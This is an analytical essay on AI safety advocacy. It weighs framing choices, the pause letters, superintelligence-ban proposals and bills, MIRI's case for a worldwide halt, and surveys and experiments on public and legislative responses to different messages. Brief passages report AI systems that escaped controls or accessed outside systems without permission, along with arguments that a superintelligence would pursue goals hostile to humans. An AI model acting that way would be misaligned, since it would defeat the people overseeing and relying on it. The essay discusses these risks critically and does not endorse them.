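Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors tried to solve this problem in a July 2026 essay. As Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, they recommended a deal among the major world powers in which the United States and China would accept a "verified slowdown". Companies would be open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work. This proposal addresses the fear of China because neither country would have to trust the other.

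A deal between the United States and China would still be politically difficult. Trump called international control of AI a "globalist scheme" at the United Nations that September, as CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) reported. A deal between the two governments might not need the kind of control he rejected, but it would still restrict American companies. Advocates who have used distrust of China to win chip controls could also find it harder to persuade the same politicians to sign an agreement with China.

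### What a borrowed goal leaves out

When advocates justify a proposal by a goal officials already hold, they invite officials to judge the proposal by that goal. Suppose an advocate argues for safety tests by saying they will raise public confidence and encourage people to use AI. If the tests reveal a danger that justifies a halt, the advocate cannot defend the halt as a way to increase use. Officials may also find that publicity raises confidence more cheaply than testing does.

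Lutnick's phrase "demonstrable risks" also leaves out the risks of superintelligence. Testers can demonstrate that a current model gives useful advice on making a chemical weapon, but they cannot demonstrate what a superintelligence would do until somebody has built one, and advocates of a ban believe that would be too late. A security frame can be broader. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle treated danger from the models themselves as a security risk, alongside danger from criminals.

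The state reports that Migineishvili and colleagues studied are a useful place to look for missing options, because committees wrote them to help states decide what to do about AI. The researchers scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it discussed the benefits of AI in each of nine areas, and separately on how fully it discussed the risks. The 18 reports together received 30 of a possible 36 points for benefits in government services and 21 for risks. They received no points for risks in agriculture.

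The researchers also compared the reports with 65 research documents that classify AI risks. Of those documents, 48% mentioned AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, but none of the state reports did. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 57% of the documents and in 13% or 16% of the reports (the paper gives both figures). The possibility of slowing or refusing AI adoption was "largely absent".

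Most of the committees had called for responsible governance, but many of them treated AI as unstoppable. New Jersey's committee rejected waiting until people understood the technology better, saying "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay". Vermont's committee recommended no new state regulations specific to AI.

The choice of frame is only one possible explanation. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry and only three from civic groups, so the committee may have neglected slower adoption because few participants wanted it. The comparison with research also exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the 65 documents were meant to catalogue risks and the state reports had other purposes. The committees also finished before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The study therefore shows that a committee can fully adopt the language of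 balanced, responsible innovation without considering slower adoption, but not that the language caused the omission.

### When institutions take over the words

Some critics think the word "safety" makes it too easy for companies to hide harm. In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024) says a company may have to remove errors and keep hackers out before it can call a system safe, but neither step deals with harm that nobody can see. He imagines an AI system that rejects a job applicant for reasons connected with her race or gender. The system has no obvious fault and nobody has attacked it, but if it gives no reasons for its decision, she may have no evidence to support a complaint. He argues that companies could present such systems as safe, giving harmful products a "veneer of safety". He would look instead for openness about a system's code and training data, the objectives its designers gave it,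 and the reasons for each decision.

This is a version of the safetywashing charge. His mechanism is plausible, but his evidence that it has already influenced law is weak. He contrasts a 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, which was mostly concerned with the safety of people, with a 2023 press release about making AI safe, and concludes that people had become a lower priority. But the press release also promised respect for fundamental rights, and its wording does not show what changed in the law. Britain's renaming of its institute is better evidence for his worry, because the government told the institute not to focus on bias, though Kyle assigned that subject to other programmes.

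On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the American testing centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. David Krueger, an AI professor who founded the advocacy group Evitable, objected that the word already refers to vastly superhuman AI that would be very hard or impossible to control. The order also applies it to the chatbots people already use.

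The order has little legal force for now. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute and puts no obligations on private parties. It does give a presidential adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence", which Congress could then adopt or ignore. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed to possible confusion with the older meaning, which matters to the legislators who want to ban superintelligence. The drafters of a bill can define precisely which systems they would prohibit, whatever the government calls them, but campaigners cannot do this on a placard or in a thirty-second advertisement, and some voters may think that the campaigners want to ban AI altogether.

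## Confronting institutions and demanding a fundamental change

Some advocates accuse an institution of wrongdoing, or demand a change that would alter its purpose, rather than fitting their case to its existing goals. An accusation may alienate the institution, and a very large demand may lose the support of people who agree about the problem but think the remedy excessive.

### An accusation over a small demand

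In the 2025 campaign over Google DeepMind's safety pledge, the parliamentarians' letter to Demis Hassabis called the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Yet a company that already tests its models could grant the letter's three disclosure requests without stopping any of its work.

TIME, which saw the letter before its publication on 29 August, counted 60 signatories, while PauseAI's page lists 63. Only 14 of the 63 sat in the House of Commons, while 22 sat in the House of Lords, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and 27 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

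The campaigners could be blunt because they were holding Google to a standard it had accepted. Google had made commitments in Seoul in May 2024 and, Fortune reported, had pledged at the White House in 2023 to publish a report with every major release more powerful than existing models. The letter mentioned extinction, but people could agree that companies should keep their promises without believing in that danger. Its signatories included Desmond Swayne, a Conservative, and Siân Berry, a Green.

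The letter also complained that Google would not confirm whether government agencies had tested the model. On the day the letter appeared, a company spokesperson said that Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. This small disclosure to a journalist answered part of the letter's request to name outside testers. The company maintained that it had kept its commitments, and the statement Nolan quotes did not include the definition of deployment or the timetable for reports that the letter had requested.

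Google could fairly reply that its rivals were no better. According to Nolan, Meta's report on its Llama 4 model was about as brief, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model advanced enough to need one. PauseAI's British branch had a practical reason to choose Google DeepMind, which is the only leading developer headquartered in Britain. Still, protesting against a company for honouring a pledge late may discourage it from signing another.

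### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

The best-known transformative demands have come in open letters, a book and, most recently, a bill. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of more powerful systems. It also asked for independent audits, government tracking of large computing facilities and public money for safety research. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the request was narrow and would allow other AI research and the use of products already on the market to continue.

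No laboratory paused. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July, and a year after the letter the institute complained of vast investments in ever larger models. Some critics thought the demand was unworkable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. Others credited the letter with making governments treat AI as urgent, though this was not a change in policy.

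The demand for a ban on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 soon became obsolete. By August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, several companies had already trained more powerful models. Campaigners who tie a demand to a particular model have to keep revising it, and each time they remind the public that the last version failed.

The second text, dated 30 May 2023, was a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, more than 100 professors of AI, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence did not ask the company leaders to do anything, which made it easy for them to sign but also makes it hard to say whether it succeeded. Governments paid AI much more attention over the following year, but none treated it as a danger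 comparable to nuclear war. By October 2025 the White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, had dismissed "existential risk", and its AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

The company signatures also led some commentators to suspect a public relations motive. A warning that a product could end humanity signals to investors that the product is powerful, and it may justify rules that only large companies can afford to follow. JD Vance has made the second argument against regulation, saying it would "entrench the tech incumbents that we actually have". The suspicion is reasonable when a chief executive signs a statement that requires nothing of the company, but it is much less plausible when the signer is a university professor or wants the product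 banned.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for all countries to halt the large-scale development of general AI, with a possible exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They argue that developers cannot specify the goals that AI systems end up with after training, so a superintelligence would almost certainly pursue goals other than human welfare and would take the resources people need to live.

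No government adopted the book's proposal, and reviewers were divided. The New Yorker named it one of the best books of the year, while the reviewer for the New York Times compared it to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that it failed to make an evidence-based scientific case. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises the AI industry, found the situation worrying but not nearly as bad as the book claims.

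The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Governments should lift the ban only once most scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controlled, and the public firmly supports building it. The statement does not name a model or set a period, so it will not expire as the 2023 letter did. But it does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree or measure public support.

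The call for a prohibition drew unusually varied signatories. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day.

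The signatories disagreed about what the statement called for. One wrote in Asia Times that it was a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban". Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The text allows both readings, because a conditional prohibition is permanent for anyone who thinks the conditions will never be met. This ambiguity probably helped to gather signatures, but it means that legislators cannot assume every signatory supports a particular law.

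The institute published an opinion poll at the same time. According to Transformer, 30% of American adults said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who favoured unregulated development, but people who want some regulation may still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

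Eleven months later, Sanders and Casar brought the demand for a ban to Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently forbid superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. A company that broke the law could face forced dissolution, a "corporate death penalty", and an individual could face up to 20 years in prison. The summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. This is a lower bar than in the 2025 statement, which concerned AI that outperforms all humans on most of those tasks. Depending on how a court measured human performance, the bill might cover systems already in use.

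The House version deals more carefully than the pause letter did with the risk that its threshold will become outdated. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the bill's pause would generally apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and that the head of the new agency would adjust the number every year. Developers keep learning to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous systems. As of November 2026, both versions were still in committee.

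### The argument from candour

People who demand fundamental change often say they are simply being honest. Soares (2025) argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that advocates should say what they believe "loudly and often", even if they work in policy.

He begins by saying that audiences notice whether a speaker is ashamed of a belief and treat the belief accordingly. He adds that this particular fear is nothing to be ashamed of, because Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and some politicians share it. He recalls a dinner with an elected official where the boldest statement from the other guests was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought the process could start within three years.

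Soares's last premise is that listeners suspect a hidden motive when a request is too mild for the warning that comes with it. Someone who believed that AI was about to kill everybody would be unlikely to ask companies for an annual report. Soares concludes that softening the message makes advocates less credible as well as less clear.

His main evidence is the praise his book received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals about the book, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But Soares also reports that most elected officials and AI workers they asked declined to comment, and that members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. The endorsements suggest that blunt language does not repel serious people. They are weaker evidence of support for the book's policy proposal,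 since a person can recommend a book without wanting to enact what it proposes.

Soares had also advised the drafters of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, to say more about extinction and include stronger powers. One drafter, a friend of his, took the veto as proof that the bill was already slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had seen the bill as ordinary industry regulation because nobody had told them it was about survival. He concedes that the evidence fits both views, and that if candour worked in 2025, that would not show it could have worked in 2023.

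Some readers of the essay disagreed with Soares's advice to treat the danger as obvious. One replied that treating a contentious claim as obvious annoys people and may make them feel less free to raise their doubts. Soares answered that he meant the content of the message, not its tone. He thought an advocate could politely tell a senator that they need not agree, and still work with them where their interests overlap.

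Candour also does not require everyone to demand a ban. Someone who thinks the risk is small and that testing would reduce it can candidly ask for tests. The argument is only against talking about bioweapons or nuclear material out of fear of mentioning superintelligence.

Advocates who speak candidly can also be wrong in public. Hardin's announcement says that leading experts believe superintelligence is less than ten years away, and opponents will quote that if ten years pass without it. The claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is safer in one respect, because it is conditional on somebody building superintelligence, and a decade in which nobody does would not refute it. But many voters will not remember the condition. Advocates can protect themselves by saying openly how uncertain the dates are, although that makes the warning less urgent.

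### The argument from the Overton window

A demand that no government will grant may still be useful if it shifts the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme. According to this argument, people judge a proposal partly by comparing it with others, so a well-known campaign for a ban makes compulsory safety tests look moderate. Politicians who already wanted some regulation can then support the tests at less risk to themselves. On this view, the campaign for a ban has succeeded if the tests become law.

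There is some evidence for the first step. The political scientist Gabor Simonovits reported in 2017 that people in survey experiments saw a position as more centrist when it was presented alongside a more extreme one. Whether people then behave differently depends on who makes the request. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. About 17% of those who heard only this request agreed. Half agreed when the same experimenter had first asked them to counsel young offenders every week for two years and they had refused.

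The comparison between the two requests explains little of that difference. When the experimenter described the two-year commitment without requesting it, then asked about the zoo, only a quarter agreed. In a second experiment, the advantage disappeared if one person made the large request and another made the small one. Cialdini proposed that people feel obliged to return a concession, and that a requester makes one only by giving up a larger request.

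A favour to a stranger is very different from a vote on a bill, but the result is awkward for AI safety advocates because different groups usually make the large and small requests. A legislator who has turned down MIRI's proposed worldwide halt owes nothing to another organisation that wants safety tests. A single group could ask for both, but asking for the halt only in order to be refused would be inconsistent with the argument from candour.

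Events since the 2025 statement are consistent with the argument but don't confirm it. A proposed ban on superintelligence went from an open letter to a bill in less than a year, and the Los Angeles Times reported that possible 2028 presidential candidates rushed to publish their own, milder AI plans that September. However, the summer's accidents could explain both developments. According to MeriTalk, Sanders's office justified the bill by citing incidents in which systems made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped controls or accessed outside systems without permission. When the bill appeared, members of Congress were still struggling to agree on much smaller measures.

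A large demand could also narrow the range of policies politicians will consider. If voters come to associate AI safety with shutting down an industry, a politician may avoid even a reporting rule for fear of seeming to support a shutdown.

### The argument from necessity

MIRI's reason for demanding a worldwide halt is that it thinks smaller measures will fail. The MIRI communications strategy of 2024 gives its objective as convincing the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI, and says that "nothing less than this" will prevent such systems from destroying humanity. With the reasoning of Yudkowsky and Soares's book filled in, the argument runs as follows:

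1. A superintelligence built by anything like present methods would very probably kill everyone.
2. Tests, published reports and liability rules would not prevent this, because nobody knows how to give such a system the right goals or to correct it once it is more capable than people.
3. Those measures leave companies free to build it, and a single developer in any country would be enough.
4. Therefore only a worldwide halt would remove the danger, and a campaign that wins less has made no progress against it.

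According to the same strategy, policymakers "deal mostly in compromise", giving a little in one place to gain in another. Compromise is normally a strength of politics, but if the argument is right, it is a serious obstacle here because a partial halt would still leave somebody free to build the system. MIRI later described the goal as ambitious and made expanding its communications team a priority.

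Most critics attack the first premise. The letter to Hassabis cited a risk of 10% or more, which is alarming but far from near-certain, and one person who replied to Soares had met educated sceptics who put it at 1% or less. Someone who believes those lower figures may still want a ban, but they must also believe that today's developers have some chance of making superintelligence safe. Care and testing would presumably improve that chance, so the second premise would no longer hold.

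Suppose the risk of extinction is 20%, and a campaign for a halt would remove all of it but has a 1% chance of success. On average, the campaign lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points. A testing law that would remove a tenth of the risk and has a 50% chance of passing lowers it by a full point. Advocates who neglected the law to campaign for the halt would then be making people less safe. But if the law would remove none of the risk, as the second premise implies, the halt is the better choice even with a 1% chance of success. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether modest measures reduce the risk at all.

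Modest measures can also provide some of what a ban needs. The agency in Sanders and Casar's bill would monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal, which requires trained inspectors, reliable tests and access to companies' records. A government that had already passed a law on testing would have some of these. Defenders of the necessity argument can support such a law as preparation for a ban, but they can then no longer claim that passing it is no progress.

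They also have to break with those who make large demands in order to shift the Overton window. The two groups can campaign for the same ban for years. But if Congress then offers a testing law on condition that they stop demanding the ban, the group trying to shift the window has what it wanted, while the group that wants the ban itself has reason to refuse.

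## How framing changes public opinion

Other critics of AI complain that when advocates speak openly about extinction, their frightening talk distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. In such experiments, researchers randomly choose who reads which message, so any later difference between the groups should come from the message rather than the readers.

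### Extinction and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments in the first half of 2024, two with Americans and one with both Americans and Britons. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Another group read about present harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

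The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point.

Reading headlines about AI catastrophe did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

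The experiments are good evidence that a warning about extinction does not make individuals care less about bias or job losses. But participants could rate both extinction and these other harms highly, while newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. The critics' complaint is partly about those institutions, which the experiments did not study.

### When people have to choose a message

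An advocate writing a leaflet needs to know which message to put first. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared 18 messages in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the strongest and weakest of four messages in each.

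Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least across wordings.

The researchers concluded that messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to "mobilize" people. They asked respondents which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, but did not observe whether anyone did. They also compared the messages only with one another, without a control group, so they could not tell whether the top-ranked message would persuade many people or hardly any. Participants in their focus groups cared about losing work but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely connected the problem to politics, which is a reason for caution about the jobs message.

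The authors work in campaigning and communications at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They use the results to argue for a strategy, and overstate one finding. They write in their summary that existential risk performed worst "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Many safety advocates consider such weapons one of the main catastrophic dangers of AI, so the survey is stronger evidence against abstract talk of extinction than against talk of catastrophe in general.

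Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with harms people already recognise and use the resulting pressure to win broader rules. For example, public anger over teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which might also reduce catastrophic risks. They concede that such a campaign could win only age limits for chatbots. Their survey measured which messages people preferred, so it cannot show which laws would follow.

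### Fearful and hopeful warnings

Warnings about extinction can also differ in tone. A master's student at the University of Oxford, who posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Johanna, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

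The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave the risk of extinction the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group. The article also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance. Johanna's analysis suggested that the hopeful article did well partly because its readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. By contrast, Benford found a sense of powerlessness among nuclear disarmament activists. The fearful and hopeful articles both slightly increased people's intention to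 read more about the risks and discuss them.

These results warrant caution. Johanna wrote that the dissertation tested too many things without robust hypotheses and that choosing the statistical methods had been difficult. The dissertation also used only one article for each tone, so, as a forum reader pointed out, something other than tone could explain an article's effect.

### Five outcomes that researchers measure

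The best tone depended on what Johanna measured, and the best subject likewise depends on what a study measures. Hoes and Gilardi measured whether people believe AI could cause a catastrophe, while Trippenbach and colleagues asked about willingness to act. People can believe in a danger without worrying about it day to day, or support a policy without being willing to do anything for it. Salience is a separate measure, because it depends on what else people care about. A warning about extinction can therefore change beliefs and still be a poor way to recruit people for a campaign.

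The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and found much more support for regulating AI than worry about it. It estimated that 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI and 51% supported a pause on some AI research, but 72% worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. Worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do net harm than with believing it might cause extinction. The researchers thought this might be because losing a job is easier to imagine than extinction.

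In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read one of three invented political statements about automation and AI, or no statement (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). The statements concerned jobs and the economy, not extinction. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, the optimistic one promised to promote the technology, and the balanced one promised both. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene and whether participants would sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org.

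The table applies their estimated effects to groups of 1,000 people.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Say they would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 450 |
| Optimistic | 614 | 420 |
| Balanced | 680 | 415 |
| Pessimistic | 707 | No clear change from 450 |

The balanced statement gained 40 supporters of intervention and lost 35 people who would sign a petition. Whether a campaign would adopt it therefore depends on whether the campaign measured only policy support or only willing signers. Nearly all of the loss came from the optimistic petition, so an advocate of tighter rules might not mind. The pessimistic statement, which is closest to what a safety campaign would use, increased policy support the most but did not recruit any more signers.

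Most of the people who promised to sign a petition did not. Almost 43% of participants said they would, but only about 3%, or roughly one in 14 of those who had promised, signed after the researchers gave them a link at the end of the survey. The researchers could not trace which statement the signers had read, so they could not say which one produced the most signatures. A message test that measures only stated willingness, as the one by Trippenbach and colleagues did, may be a poor guide to what people will do.

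### The Hugging Face break-in as an argument

Advocates often quote warnings from the heads of AI companies. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that this persuades only part of the American public. Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in late July and again in August. Participants used dials to register their reactions as they heard a script. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

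For the August groups, the researchers replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made future catastrophes seem plausible to people who might otherwise have dismissed the idea as fearmongering.

This is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because Engagious gave no figures and had no control group. The researchers also changed other parts of the script, acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction and replacing the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising. But the result fits Benford and Snow's account of resonance.

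Participants in July had already supported all six of the policies Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of serious incidents and a "kill switch" for turning AI off in a crisis. An advocate who wants only these measures may therefore not need to convince people that catastrophe is plausible. The six did not include a ban on superintelligence, which is much harder to justify to someone worried only about present harms.

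Conservatives in the focus groups were more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation" in general, because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Their support is encouraging for treaty advocates, but a few focus groups cannot show how common this view is among conservative voters.

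In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested the effect of the messenger more rigorously. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's environmental benefits, read about its environmental costs, or read nothing. Some participants received the message from a scientist and others from a journalist. The messenger clearly affected only one of the many outcomes measured, a preference for refrigerators with AI.

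The message itself changed beliefs much more than policy support. Reading about the costs lowered people's belief that AI would help the environment by about 29 points on a scale from −100 to 100, but raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by only about five points on a scale of the same length. Neither messenger had an obvious stake in the subject, so the experiment does not contradict Engagious' finding about company leaders, whom conservatives may have distrusted for reasons unrelated to AI.

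In Britain, attacks on the owners of AI are among the messages that do well. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* used focus groups, a survey of 2,774 adults and live tests of five policy messages. It reports that even most supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, preferred a frame that criticised billionaires to a pro-business one. A pro-business message may be easy to beat, so this comparison does not show how criticising billionaires would fare against a warning about children or loss of control.

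### Wide support, low priority

Polls regularly find large majorities for regulating AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the pollsters described it. Support was lowest for testing the most capable models on national security grounds. Advocates who use a security frame because it appeals to officials may therefore not be using the one most popular with voters. However, the descriptions proposed different policies as well as giving different justifications.

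In the same poll, 86% of voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, especially if the statement mentions no drawbacks. According to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), most voters preferred measures for releasing AI safely to either a ban or no rules. The institute has an interest in AI policy, but it also had reason to publish how much its results changed with the wording, since it was arguing that there was a majority however the question was worded.

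People who want regulation may still give AI a low priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. While 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Convincing more voters that AI could kill everyone would therefore not necessarily make it an election issue.

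Europeans also ranked AI low. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Without prompting, respondents considered the use of AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

People can be uneasy about AI without rejecting it. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 Americans in March 2026 and found that 57% thought AI was advancing too fast, yet 44% were optimistic about its future development and 41% were pessimistic. Many people evidently want AI but want it to arrive more slowly, which is easier to reconcile with a demand for testing than with a permanent ban.

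Some of the strongest opposition to AI concerns local data centres. In a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Among employed respondents, 41% worried that they would lose their job or have their hours reduced because of AI. The share was 50% among employed Democrats and 32% among employed Republicans. A campaign about jobs may therefore reach more people than one about extinction but appeal more to Democrats.

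All of these polls predate the Hugging Face break-in, and they do not show whether it moved AI up voters' list of priorities.

### Time, counter-arguments and votes

The effects of reading one message may not last. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups in support for intervention or for any specific policy. The smaller sample made small effects harder to detect, and events such as Donald Trump's election happened in the meantime. Real campaigns also repeat their messages, which may make the effects last longer than those of a single reading.

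Campaigns also face counter-arguments from opponents. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, the research group AI Impacts showed arguments about AI risk to about 570 people. Their estimates of the risk of extinction rose by an average of 1.3% without counter-arguments, but when the researchers also presented counter-arguments, more people lowered their estimate than raised it. Answers also varied according to whether people used a text box, a slider or buttons, so the small 1.3% rise needs confirmation from the original data or another study.

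Opinions shifted much more among a live audience at Harvard University, even though it heard both sides. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records the answers of 89 people who attended a talk and a conversation about extinction. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and the views of those who knew least about the subject changed most. But the attendees had chosen to come, and their initial estimate was already high. The study had no control group and measured opinions immediately before and after the event.

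Mentioning opposing views also appears to lower support for a pause in AI research. YouGov, a polling company, found 58% to 61% support in early 2023, while Rethink Priorities found 51% when it mentioned that some technology leaders disagreed with the proposal. The two organisations drew their samples differently, so the counter-argument may not explain the whole gap. YouGov also found 60% support on a question that included a short statement of opposition.

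Votes are the hardest outcome to infer from a survey, because voters must weigh AI against other issues. Battiston and colleagues cite research by Borwein and others, which found that offshoring increased support for candidates who promised to protect workers more than automation and AI did. The messages that persuade voters may also not persuade legislators, and people may react differently to an argument when they hear it from protesters.

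A poll about a hypothetical danger can also underestimate how strongly people will react if it happens. Jain compared AI with abortion in the United States, where polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular but not how much it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. If he is right, the low priority that voters gave AI in June 2026 may be a poor predictor of how they would vote after a serious AI accident.

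## How lawmakers respond to different messages

Unlike survey participants, legislators haven't agreed to listen, so an advocate has to get their attention before trying to persuade them.

### Stories, facts and clicks

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) provides the best evidence on how to get lawmakers' attention. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021, sending each office one of six messages at random. Some messages told a story, some gave expert information, and the control messages only gave background on the think tank. Each kind came in two versions, one about economic and international competition and the other about ethics. The competition story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police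 wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

Compared with the control messages, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. The researchers considered the two equally effective. The ethical and competitive frames also did equally well, regardless of the legislators' party.

Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. The percentages are relative to the control group, so they can make a small effect sound large. If 50 out of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control message, a 34% increase would mean 67 engaged with the story and 933 still did not. Opening a fact sheet also doesn't commit a lawmaker to vote for a policy.

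Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did states that had not yet passed a law on AI. An advocate with little money may therefore do best to start with a well-staffed legislature in a state without an AI law.

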